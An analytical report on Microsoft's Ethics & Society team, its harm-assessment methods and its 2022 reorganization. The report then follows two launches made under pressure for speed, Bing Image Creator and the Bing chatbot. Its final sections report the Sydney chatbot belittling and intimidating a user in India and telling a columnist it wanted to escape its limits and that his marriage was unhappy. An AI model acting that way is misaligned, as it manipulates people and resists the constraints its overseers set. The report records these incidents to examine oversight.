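# Microsoft's October 2022 reorganization of its Ethics & Society team

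## What the Ethics & Society team did at Microsoft

Ethics & Society was a team of engineers, designers, user researchers and philosophers at Microsoft that helped product groups apply the company's AI principles to their software. It had roughly 30 members at its peak in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups, leaving about seven people. The company was then hurrying to put models from OpenAI, an AI developer it had invested in, into its own products. Staff objected, and managers answered that the work would continue inside the product teams. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023.

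### Origins and place in the company

Mira Lane, who started the team, had trained in mathematics and computer science, had worked as a developer, program manager and designer, and made video art on the side. She told Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, an interview series from the non-profit AI4ALL, that a vice president starting a business group inside Microsoft's AI and research organization had asked her to run its design team. She said she agreed on the condition that the job also include an ethics group.

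GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that she started with Ethics & Society in 2017. Arathi Sethumadhavan, who ran the team's user research, said in PolicyViz's *Episode #185*, a 2020 podcast, that the group took its then-current form around April 2018. Before that, she said, her manager had led a similar team called Biz AI and Ethics. The dates agree if 2017 marks the start of the earlier team.

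The team worked among engineers in Microsoft's cloud and AI business. In a 2019 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, Lane said her engineering group handled the company's speech, language and vision technologies. Sethumadhavan counted about 30 colleagues in 2020, which matches the peak given in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Platformer newsletter article that later made the layoff public.

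Lane later left for Google. GeekWire reported the move in 2023 and described her as most recently a partner director of Ethics & Society, but did not say when she left, so it is unclear whether she was still in charge during the October 2022 reorganization.

### Who wrote the rules and who applied them

The company-wide rules came from outside the Ethics & Society team. Microsoft dates its Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) Committee to 2017. The committee's researchers, engineers and policy experts helped draft the six principles that the company adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Aether advises senior leaders and other teams.

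The Office of Responsible AI, established in 2019 and led by Natasha Crampton, sets company policy, trains employees and handles reports of risky projects. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Crampton described the Responsible AI Council as the body that oversees the company's whole responsible AI effort. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, chair the council, and its members include the business leaders who must carry out the rules.

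The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft issued a first version internally in the fall of 2019 and tried it out on ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Microsoft (2021) acknowledged in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* that the pilot teams sometimes struggled with how open-ended the Standard was and wanted more concrete requirements. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year on a second version, which Microsoft published in June 2022 with the post *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022). This version breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements, the steps a team must take. It divides accountability, for instance, into impact assessments, data governance and human oversight. It also points to any Microsoft tools or practices that help with a requirement.

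Ethics & Society's job was to show product teams how the principles from the Office of Responsible AI applied to a particular product, such as a speech service or a camera. A former employee told Platformer that product people would look at the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's job also included creating rules in areas that had none.

Microsoft left the team out of its January 2021 account of how it organized responsible AI work, although the team was then close to its largest. Microsoft described a "hub" of three groups: Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, and an engineering group that built compliance tools. The "spokes" were Responsible AI Champs, employees in engineering and sales teams whom company leaders appointed to spot problems and advise colleagues. The most likely reason for the omission is that Ethics & Society belonged to one engineering organization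 and had no company-wide mandate. In *Discuss practices for responsible AI at Microsoft*, a training unit for other companies, Microsoft notes that some engineering groups set up their own teams to help them follow the rules, and Ethics & Society fits that description.

### How the team worked with a product group

An engagement began with what Sethumadhavan called a "formal handshake" with the leaders of the product group. Staff then worked through possible harms with the engineers, interviewed or surveyed people the product would affect, and stayed on through development. Lane said that while the engineers built their version, her team would prepare alternatives (options A to E) that the engineers could mix and choose from.

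One of Lane's examples was a device that recognizes who is in a meeting room and transcribes what they say. The team interviewed people about it and found that they behave differently when a recorder is in the room, with larger effects on women, minorities and junior staff. It took this finding to the product group and argued for a design that put privacy first and let people opt in. It was wrong to hide the device so that nobody felt watched, though that was the instinctive fix. Lane said some product teams maybe didn't enjoy having her team around.

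### Judgment Call

The team turned its basic exercise, imagining how a product could hurt someone, into a card game named Judgment Call. All it needs besides the deck is a whiteboard, pens and index cards. Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in a collection of ethics methods for designers, gives the steps:

1. The players choose a product, either a real one or a fictional scenario close to their own work.
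2. They list the stakeholders: the people who use the product, those it affects indirectly, and those it excludes.
3. Each player draws a rating card, a stakeholder card and a card with one of Microsoft's ethical principles. A wild card from the start of the game determines one further card.
4. Each player uses the cards to write a review of the product.
5. The players share their reviews and discuss them.

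The review in step four is the most important part of the game. The player writes as the stakeholder on the card, and the rating on the card sets how happy that person is. Lane gave the example of a voice recognition system in a car, with a woman as the stakeholder and a one-star rating. She would probably complain that she had to yell a lot and the system still didn't recognize her, since developers had not tuned most such systems for a diverse range of voices. Lane didn't name the principle card for this example, but fairness or inclusiveness would fit. The review gives the group a specific defect to record and fix, whereas a general discussion of fairness might have led only to agreement.

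The list in step two can include more than the people a product team usually considers its customers. IoF2020's *Game Rules*, a farm-technology game with the same kinds of card, uses the scenario of a sensor that tracks a shipment of wine. The stakeholders in that scenario include the winemaker, the insurance company and a hacker.

In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the article that launched the team's public toolkit, the team's leader wrote that many people instinctively avoid conflict and that games can make a hard conversation feel safe. Players draw cards that determine the review they write, so a junior designer who writes a scathing review of the boss's product is only following the cards. The leader also wrote that the game is no substitute for user research. Engineers can write a review as a blind customer while knowing little about being blind. The deck steers players toward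 the six principles that Microsoft had already chosen, and it has no card for an objection that fits none of them.

### Harms Modeling and Community Jury

Harms Modeling was one of two other methods that came with the launch. It borrows from threat modeling, in which security engineers list the ways an attacker could get into a system. The product team considers four kinds of harm: injury, denial of consequential services (such as a loan or a job), infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and social structures. It then rates each possible harm on factors such as severity, likelihood and frequency. The method is partly meant to give colleagues a shared vocabulary, since they may all agree to avoid "harm" but mean different things by it.

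Community Jury addresses the card game's weakness by bringing in the people its players have to imagine. Jurors from an affected community meet a product's engineers, designers and managers for an hour and a half to three hours, with a neutral moderator. They question the experts, deliberate, and work out solutions with the product team. The product team has to attend and listen, whereas it would usually be absent from a focus group.

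### Whether the team could stop a release

No public source settles whether Ethics & Society could block a product, but most of the evidence suggests its role was advisory. Lane called her team's input "recommendations" and said that product teams who disagreed should come back with evidence of their own. When the PolicyViz host asked Sethumadhavan how she convinced developers, she talked about research data, the words of affected people and the support of the product group's leaders, but did not mention any right to refuse.

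The team came closest to exercising a veto in its work on Custom Neural Voice, a service that can build a synthetic copy of a person's voice from 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances. The team interviewed voice actors, whose jobs the service threatened, and studied how to tell listeners that a voice is artificial. Sethumadhavan said that the team also created a "gating process" in which Microsoft would vet each business customer instead of selling the service openly. One company then asked to recreate the voices of dead people. According to *The Ethics Team* (2020), a Brown Alumni Magazine profile of team member Sharon Lo, the team decided that the company should not have the technology for this because the dead could not have consented.

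At least once, then, the team effectively refused a use of Microsoft's technology. But it refused only one customer's use of a service that Microsoft had already released, which is a much smaller step than withholding the service. The team also may not have had the authority to do this on its own. Microsoft's 2022 post credits the limits on Custom Neural Voice to its responsible AI program as a whole, including the "sensitive uses" review, and doesn't mention Ethics & Society.

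Formal power lay in that review. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the process. An employee reports a project that could deny someone an important service, cause serious physical or psychological harm, or infringe human rights. (These are close to three of the four kinds of harm in Harms Modeling. The fourth, erosion of democratic structures, is not on the list.) A Responsible AI Champ and the Office of Responsible AI gather the facts and look for precedents. If there are none, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group of the Aether Committee and then, if necessary, to the full committee. The company's senior leadership team decides the novel, high-impact cases.

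In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition in traffic stops and inside prisons. The working group rejected the use in traffic stops as premature and allowed a trial in the prisons, with safeguards. Although the group is an advisory body, it seems to have made the decision here. By January 2021 the process had handled more than two hundred cases. Ethics & Society has no stated role at any stage of the process, though its members could presumably report a project like any other employee.

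### Central teams and embedded staff

Ethics & Society was a central team, meaning its specialists served many product teams and reported to none of them. The alternative is to embed specialists in a product team, where they report to its managers.

People who favor central teams usually argue first that they are independent. A specialist whose manager has a launch date to meet has an obvious reason to say little about any doubts. A central team can also employ people whom no single product would keep busy, such as a philosopher, and can apply what it learned from a speech product to a camera. But because it works from outside the product teams, it may arrive late. Lo described joining product teams that had been at work for months and asking them to brainstorm all the bad things their technology could do. A central team is also small, and thirty people cannot work closely with every product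 group in a company that put more than 145,000 employees through its responsible AI course in 2020.

Embedded staff can take part from the first sketch. They know the code and the schedule, and they don't have to negotiate access to the team. Crampton argued from scale in 2023, writing that a single team or discipline "was not going to meet our objectives" and that Microsoft had copied the approach it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. The usual worry is that an embedded specialist is outnumbered and works for someone who wants to ship the product. The work may also be secondary to another job. Microsoft's Champs do it on top of a full-time role, and the company describes it as informing decision-makers "instead of policing."

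Lane thought a company needed people at both the corporate and engineering levels. A corporate body alone could end up as "PR speak," she said, while engineering teams alone would develop scattered practices that didn't together fulfill the company's principles. Her team was meant to connect the two by testing the principles on real products and telling the corporate side where they failed.

That position also limited the team's independence. The team did not report to the product groups it advised, but it belonged to the same AI organization as many of them, and the executives under pressure to ship those products could reassign its staff.

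## The October 2022 reorganization and the meeting with John Montgomery

In October 2022, Microsoft's executives reassigned all but about seven members of the Ethics & Society team. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision to the staff on a call. Platformer later obtained audio of the call, and the few remarks it published are the only known explanation from the time of the decision.

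### Montgomery's position

Platformer calls Montgomery the corporate vice president of AI. His full title was probably corporate vice president of Azure AI, the part of Microsoft's cloud business that sells AI services to other companies. VentureBeat's *AI news from Microsoft making AI easier, simpler, more responsible* gave him that title in May 2022, and Microsoft still used it on its company blog in July 2023. One of those services is the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses build on OpenAI's models. If Montgomery oversaw it, as his title suggests, the pressure he described to the team also applied to his own products.

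Montgomery already had some involvement in responsible AI. At Build, Microsoft's developer conference, he told VentureBeat about a new dashboard that combines several ways of examining a model, such as showing where it makes errors and how its answer would change if the inputs were different. A companion scorecard turns the results into a PDF for compliance officers. Two orthopedic surgeons in Britain's National Health Service had built a model that estimates a patient's risk from a hip or knee operation, and they used the dashboard to see how it produced its estimates.

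Tools like these help product teams check their own work, which is close to the arrangement Montgomery would describe to Ethics & Society in October. But they can only use a dashboard on a model that already exists, and Ethics & Society often started work while engineers were still choosing a design.

### The call

Platformer places the call after the reorganization, but Montgomery spoke of the moves as still to come, and an employee asked him to change his mind. Most likely, Microsoft had decided on the reorganization but most of the staff had not yet changed jobs. Platformer doesn't date the call, but it places the March 6, 2023 meeting that ended the team "about five months later," which suggests the call took place in early October.

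In the first remark that Platformer quotes, Montgomery said the pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, "and the ones that come after them," into customers' hands fast. Because this demand extended to later models, the staff had no reason to expect that Microsoft would rebuild the team after one busy launch.

The team also had few places to appeal. Scott, one of the two executives pressing for speed, was co-chairing the Responsible AI Council by 2023, if not earlier.

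Montgomery said that because of the pressure, much of the team would move to other areas of the organization. Some members objected, and one asked him to "please reconsider this decision." The employee accepted that business issues were involved, but said the team had always worried about Microsoft's effect on society and "the negative impacts that we've had," which the employee called significant. Because this objection was about harm Microsoft had already done, it was stronger than a warning about what the new models might do.

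"Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered. His reasons were that the pressures were the same as before and that the staff didn't have his view of the situation, for which he said they could probably be thankful. He added that a lot of stuff was "being ground up into the sausage."

Neither reason addresses the employee's point about harm. The first repeats the cause of the decision, and with the second, Montgomery was asking the staff to trust a judgment they had no way to check. He may have discussed harm elsewhere on the call, but no such remark has become public.

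Staff then asked what would happen to the team. Montgomery replied, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." He said more of the energy would go into the product teams that build Microsoft's services and software, and that the "central hub" was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities."

The "hub" he referred to was almost certainly Ethics & Society. Microsoft had used the word in 2021 for a different set of groups, including the Office of Responsible AI, but nothing suggests that those groups were handing over their work.

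A philosopher or user researcher who joins a product team brings their skills, but someone on the team is responsible for looking for harms only if a manager makes that part of their job and gives them time to do it. The published remarks include no mention of who would have that duty after the move, or of any power to delay a release, though the original team was advisory and had little such power itself.

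### How good the evidence is

Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton's Platformer article appeared in mid-March 2023. It quotes three passages from Montgomery and one from the employee who objected, which together come to fewer than 200 words, or little more than a minute of speech. Platformer has not published the full recording, and the journalists cut something from the middle of the employee's remark.

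The quotations are probably accurate, since the journalists had the audio. Microsoft gave Platformer a statement about its investment in responsible AI, and the part that Platformer printed doesn't dispute any of the remarks. The excerpts don't show how long the call lasted, what else Montgomery said about harms, or whether he explained how the new arrangement would work.

Platformer reports, in paraphrase, that Montgomery gave the pressure as the reason for the transfers. His quoted remark about pressure doesn't mention moving anyone, but his later refusal supports Platformer's reading. When asked to reconsider the decision, he said he wouldn't because "the pressures remain the same," which makes sense only if the pressures had led to the decision.

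The evidence that the transfers happened is stronger than the evidence for why they happened. Platformer reported that most of the team moved to other jobs within Microsoft. In April 2023 the New York Times confirmed the transfers through four people, some of whom may also have been Platformer's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. In May 2023 Crampton, of the Office of Responsible AI, confirmed the transfers in a post for Microsoft, though she said only that they had happened the previous year.

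The number of people who moved is less certain. If most of the team moved and about seven people stayed, at least eight moved. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, so no more than about 23 moved. The actual number may be lower, because people could have left in the two years before the reorganization.

### Confusion with the March layoff

Montgomery's remarks became public only after Microsoft had closed the team, in an article that opened with news of the closure. Some outlets then treated the remarks as the company's reason for closing the team. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) attributed the closure largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott. It added that Microsoft had cut the team to get OpenAI's models to customers faster, and that Montgomery had given this explanation.

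Montgomery cited the pressure to explain the transfers, five months before Microsoft eliminated the team. He can't have been explaining the elimination, because he said on the same call that the team was not going away. MSPoweruser's *Did Microsoft just kill its ethics and society team* correctly tied the pressure to the transfers in its text. But its headline was a question about whether Microsoft had killed the team to ship AI products faster, and a reader could easily take Montgomery's remarks as the answer.

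The pressure for speed may well have contributed to the closure too. Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) presented this as a guess. It dated Montgomery's remarks to late 2022 and then said it was "easy to interpret" the layoff as the removal of "bothersome friction."

Another error appears in Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, which reported that Montgomery had allegedly assured the remaining employees that their jobs were safe. In the published excerpts, he talks about the team and its work but makes no promise about anyone's job. His assurance about the team is also slightly ambiguous. Platformer understood him to mean that Microsoft would not eliminate the team, which is the natural reading. But the "it" that was "evolving" could also be the work, which could continue in product teams without an Ethics & Society team.

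### Microsoft's later explanation

Crampton wrote in her post that in 2022 Microsoft made "critical new investments" in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service. She said the company also moved former Ethics & Society members into some of its user research and design teams to give those teams specialist expertise. She didn't mention Montgomery, Scott's and Nadella's demands, or any need for speed.

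The two accounts mostly cover different subjects. Montgomery told the staff why the change was happening, while Crampton described where the money and the people went. She gave little reason for the 2022 changes beyond a general remark that the company's needs had evolved. She was more specific about the decision to close what remained of the team, citing Microsoft's experience of which structures work best.

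Both accounts can therefore be true. A company in a hurry to sell OpenAI's models would naturally invest in the team that runs the service it sells them through. On that view, Crampton's first change was one result of the pressure Montgomery described.

The two accounts are less consistent about where the specialists went. Montgomery spoke of the "individual product teams" that build software, whereas Crampton named user research and design teams. The accounts agree if these teams each belonged to a single product, but such teams can also serve many products, in which case Microsoft would have moved people from one central team to another. Crampton didn't say which kind she meant. She described the change to the Azure OpenAI Service team separately and didn't say that any of the specialists joined it.

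It is also unclear what the investments paid for. Crampton listed them as a change to Microsoft's responsible AI work, which suggests that at least some of the money went to people or tools to make the service safer. But she gave no figures and didn't describe any new jobs.

Montgomery is probably the better source on the motive for the decision, and Crampton on where the specialists went. Montgomery was talking privately to the people affected, before any public criticism, so he had little need to protect the company's image, though a manager with bad news often finds it easier to blame his superiors. Crampton was defending a program she helped run, two months after the closure had drawn wide attention.

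### The missing step in Montgomery's reasoning

Written out as an argument, Montgomery's explanation looks like this:

1. Scott and Nadella want OpenAI's current and future models in customers' hands very fast.
2. This pressure has not eased.
3. Moving most of Ethics & Society to other groups will help Microsoft meet that demand.
4. Most of the team will therefore move, and the decision stands.

The published excerpts contain the first two steps and the conclusion, but not the third step. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow. A company that wants to release powerful new models quickly could just as well enlarge its central ethics team so that reviews don't delay launches.

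One way to fill the gap is to suppose that speed called for more ethics help inside the products, and there is a good case for this. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees reported good experiences when they joined a product at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. Often, though, product teams came to them after training the model, and everyone scrambled to fix problems just before the launch. Embedded staff could save time by preventing that scramble.

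One director made Crampton's argument from scale to Ali and colleagues, telling them that small teams couldn't audit everything and that each product team at his company had its own standards and launch reviews. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His case shows how a product team can miss problems when it is the only one looking for them.

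The other possibility is that moving faster required less scrutiny from the central team. Even without a veto, Ethics & Society could slow a project down by raising problems and asking for changes, and a smaller team would make fewer such requests. This fits the accounts of ethics workers at other companies, who told Ali and colleagues that product managers resisted whenever a recommendation was likely to delay a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's product.

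Moving the specialists into product teams would not remove that conflict. Ali and colleagues found that companies tend to judge employees by what they add to product metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Someone who delays a launch to investigate a possible harm may get a poor review even if they are doing the job well.

Another, simpler explanation may be that Microsoft needed more designers and researchers for its OpenAI products, and Ethics & Society employed both. In that case, the transfers were mainly a way to find staff, and the effect on ethics work was incidental. Crampton's statement that the moves brought specialist expertise to the new teams counts against this, but it doesn't show how much time the specialists then spent on ethics.

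The move into product teams looks more like a consequence of the decision than its purpose, but the evidence is thin because so little of the call is public. Montgomery did say that more of the energy would go into the products, which slightly supports the idea that the aim was to provide more help there. According to Platformer, however, he said this only when staff asked about the team's future. When the employee raised the harm to society, he had an obvious chance to say that the new arrangement would catch more of it, but he talked about the pressure again.

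Even if Montgomery sincerely wanted more ethics work inside the products, the arrangement suited some concerns better than others. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. These workers lacked authority over products, and had most success when they could present a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality. For example, a product manager will want to fix a speech system that fails for some customers. Concerns that fit neither description were much harder to act on. The employee's worry about Microsoft's effect on society was one of these, because a product can work perfectly for its customers and still hurt other people.

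The transfers also had a drawback, whatever the motive. Ethics workers with little formal authority depend on knowing the right engineers and managers, and Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganizations break up these relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Ethics & Society's specialists had built such contacts across many products. After the move, they would have to win the trust of new colleagues just as those colleagues were hurrying to release OpenAI's models.

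## Two launches made under the pressure for speed: Bing Image Creator and the Bing chatbot

Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whose demands Montgomery cited in October 2022, had worried about Google since at least 2019. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that June, he wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. GeekWire reports that Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, most of Microsoft's money would come from sales of Azure, the cloud business that included Montgomery's products.

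### The pressure in 2022

By April 2022, Nadella was also worried about depending on OpenAI. In an internal email, he compared the partnership to Microsoft's early one with IBM and wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to end up in IBM's position. In the early 1980s, IBM had let Microsoft, then a small company, supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft came away with the better business.

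The email became public in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyer presented it at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI," GeekWire reported from the courtroom audio. He said the company couldn't build two supercomputers, one for each partner, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

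The email is better evidence of a motive than of a deadline, because a company that fears its supplier might move slowly and build its own models. But Microsoft had already given up computing power for OpenAI's models, and the obvious way to get a return was to sell products that used them.

In notes that became another trial exhibit, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach this figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. This account of what the two executives wanted is third-hand, through Altman and then Murati, and Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case. Still, Montgomery named the same two people in the same year. GeekWire's accounts of the filings and testimony support Montgomery's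 general description of the pressure, but they mention no 2022 schedule for releasing a Microsoft product.

In early summer 2022, a small group of Microsoft's senior leaders and responsible AI experts began using OpenAI technology similar to ChatGPT, which came out later. According to Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), the company had expected AI to reach this level around 2033. The New York Times reported that Nadella decided over the summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. Microsoft also began negotiating its $10 billion investment in OpenAI that summer.

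OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the pressure Montgomery described in October can't have been a reaction to its success. But ChatGPT gave Microsoft a new reason to hurry. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it, and told him "sooner is best."

Google's rush seems to have started later. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, that the attention ChatGPT was getting had led to pressure at both companies to move faster. The New York Times later reviewed a recording of Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, telling her staff about a meeting of executives. She said Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had told the executives to speed up AI projects because these were now the company's priority, though some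 of the executives said they would keep to their safety standards. Gennai and Montgomery were both passing on demands from above to employees whose job was to look for harms, but Montgomery was also telling his staff that most of them would be moved to other jobs.

### Bing Image Creator

Bing Image Creator uses DALL-E, an OpenAI system, to make pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft launched it in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganization. It was one of the first public products of the partnership with OpenAI.

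Ethics & Society wrote a memo that year about the risks of Bing Image Creator. In Microsoft's tests, prompts containing just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works," the team wrote in the memo, which Platformer quotes. The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand.

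In the memo, the team also criticized OpenAI's terms of service, which had recently started giving users full ownership of the images they made. The team argued that it is ethically suspect to tell the person who typed the prompt that they own the image if the system in effect reproduces an artist's work. It added that probably few artists had agreed to let developers train AI on their work.

Much of this appealed to Microsoft's own interests. The team asked the company to act before the problem damaged its brand. This was probably sensible, since the ethics workers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had the most success with similar arguments.

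The memo's proposed remedies included two that Platformer describes:

1. **Blocking names.** Bing would refuse prompts that contained the name of a living artist.
2. **A marketplace.** When someone searched for an artist's name, Bing would show them work by that artist that they could buy.

Blocking names would have been easier to build than the marketplace, since it needs little more than a list and a filter. It would have stopped the simple prompts used in the tests, although a user could still describe an artist's style without naming the artist. The marketplace would have given artists some income, but Microsoft would have had to handle the sales and persuade artists to join. Neither remedy would have addressed the use of artists' work in training.

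Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without adopting either remedy. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team.

Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes. The memo probably had some effect, but the only evidence is Microsoft's own statement, and Platformer printed no details of the changes. It's also unclear why Microsoft turned down the two remedies. Managers may have worried about delay, or thought that a filter would be too easy to get around.

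If Microsoft changed the tool before the October launch because of the memo, the team must have finished the memo by then, when it still had most of its members or was only just losing them. So the team was probably still large when it recommended the two remedies and failed to get them adopted. If it had kept its staff, it could have continued to argue for them as the tool reached more countries, but it would have been arguing with the same managers.

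Artists' consent soon became a legal issue for another company. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for allegedly training improperly on more than 12 million Getty images. The accusation was close to the memo's concern about training data, but it doesn't confirm the team's prediction about Microsoft's brand. Banning artists' names in prompts would not have prevented such a lawsuit.

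### Early warnings about a chatbot

According to The New York Times, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents around May 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the facts that society relies on. The newspaper didn't say how many of these employees belonged to Ethics & Society, but the team still had most of its members at the time.

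A product team can't do much about warnings this broad. It can test whether a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a medicine, but it has no good way to test before launch whether millions of users will think less carefully. The natural response for someone who took these harms seriously would have been to delay or cancel the chatbot, and nobody had clearly given Ethics & Society the power to do either.

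Some staff objected more narrowly that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up. Microsoft had found this problem in its own tests in the summer of 2022, when a team from several disciplines worked with OpenAI to see how the new technology behaved without any added safeguards. The team found that it could produce stereotypes and convincing false statements.

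Microsoft tried to reduce this problem. Natasha Crampton told the New York Times that the company made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. The chatbot also cited its sources so that users could check them. The warnings may have contributed to this design, but Microsoft had a commercial reason to connect the chatbot to its search engine anyway.

The staff also disagreed with Crampton about access to information. Three people who worked on the chatbot told the newspaper that its ethics specialists couldn't get answers about what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Crampton replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, and that "key people" had access to the training data. Both accounts could be true if the ethics specialists were not among those people. Specialists who know what data a model was trained on can guess which groups it will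 stereotype or which subjects it will get wrong, and test those first instead of having to find the problems by trial and error.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the tests in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more formal check on new models, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold needs a review before its first release or its deployment in a product. For the review, staff document how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and include the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft then does its own safety review of the product that uses the model.

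The board had a defined place in the release process, which Ethics & Society never clearly had, but the tests in India suggest that Microsoft could still bypass the board.

In November 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney on Bing users in India. Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports that by late that month, some of them were complaining on the company's public question-and-answer forum about its behavior. Fortune (2023) describes the chatbot telling a user named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless," and adding that nobody would believe a complaint. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and Gupta either delusional or paranoid.

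Journalists noticed these complaints only in February 2023, after the chatbot's wider launch. Microsoft then told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. It gave Futurism a similar statement, which described Sydney as an old code name. A reader would naturally conclude that the Indian users had been talking to an older system than the one Microsoft had just launched.

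In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on Bing users in India in 2022. According to a summary of their findings by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, the users didn't know they were using GPT-4, the Deployment Safety Board had not cleared the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test but later confirmed it.

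OpenAI's board also learned of the test by accident. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the magazine's account of an employee taking director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asking whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "it just was kind of completely ignored."

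Microsoft's 2023 statements could still be literally true if the company started with earlier models in 2020 and brought in GPT-4 two years later. But reporters were asking about complaints from November 2022, and Microsoft's answer about 2020 didn't identify the model those users had used. No public evidence shows that GPT-4 in particular generated the replies to Gupta, and the tests may have used several models.

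Microsoft's description of the board to the British government lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed, and doesn't mention the test in India. That account would be accurate if the review took place after that test and before the general launch. Microsoft may have thought that a small test didn't count as a release. But the people in the test were ordinary Bing users, and the review was meant to find a model's dangers before such people used it.

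If Microsoft could skip a review it had designed with OpenAI, it could presumably also have ignored advice from an ethics team of thirty. This is the strongest reason to doubt that keeping Ethics & Society at full size would have changed the chatbot's release.

### The February 2023 launch

In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also advised Microsoft early that year not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes the report and notes that Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI had some interest in a delay because Bing would compete with ChatGPT, but it also knew the model better than anyone at Microsoft did.

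Microsoft had a lot to gain from being early. When it relaunched Bing, it told investors that every one percent of the search market it took from Google would add $2 billion in annual revenue.

Microsoft did test the chatbot before releasing it. It told the British government that it had worked with OpenAI on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and had then run many more rounds on the chatbot itself. Other testers used it as an ordinary person would. Microsoft also built partly automated ways to measure how often the chatbot gave harmful answers or answers that its sources didn't support. It first opened the chatbot to a limited group so it could fix problems before a wider release.

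Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023. About a week later, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours and was left "deeply unsettled," as Mollman (2023) recounts. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the limits of the search engine, and that it loved him and he was not happily married. It also argued with other users. In mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported.

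Scott told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, because such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." He may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft had already run the chatbot outside it, in India, where users had reported hostile replies more than two months before the launch.

Microsoft's main fix was a simple limit on conversation length. The chatbot tended to go wrong in long conversations, so the company limited each one to five turns before the end of February, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports. It could have set such a limit before the launch if it had known that long conversations were the problem. The complaints from India showed that the chatbot could turn hostile, but it's less clear that they could have shown anyone that length was the cause.

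A larger ethics team might have helped most here. Someone needed to read the complaints, work out what they had in common and tell the engineers. Ethics & Society's user researchers did similar work, and it required no power to stop a launch. With a few more of them on the project, someone might have connected the Indian complaints to long conversations and suggested the limit in January. But the few people who remained on the team were working with the Bing group in those months, and no public document shows whether they saw the complaints or what they said about them.

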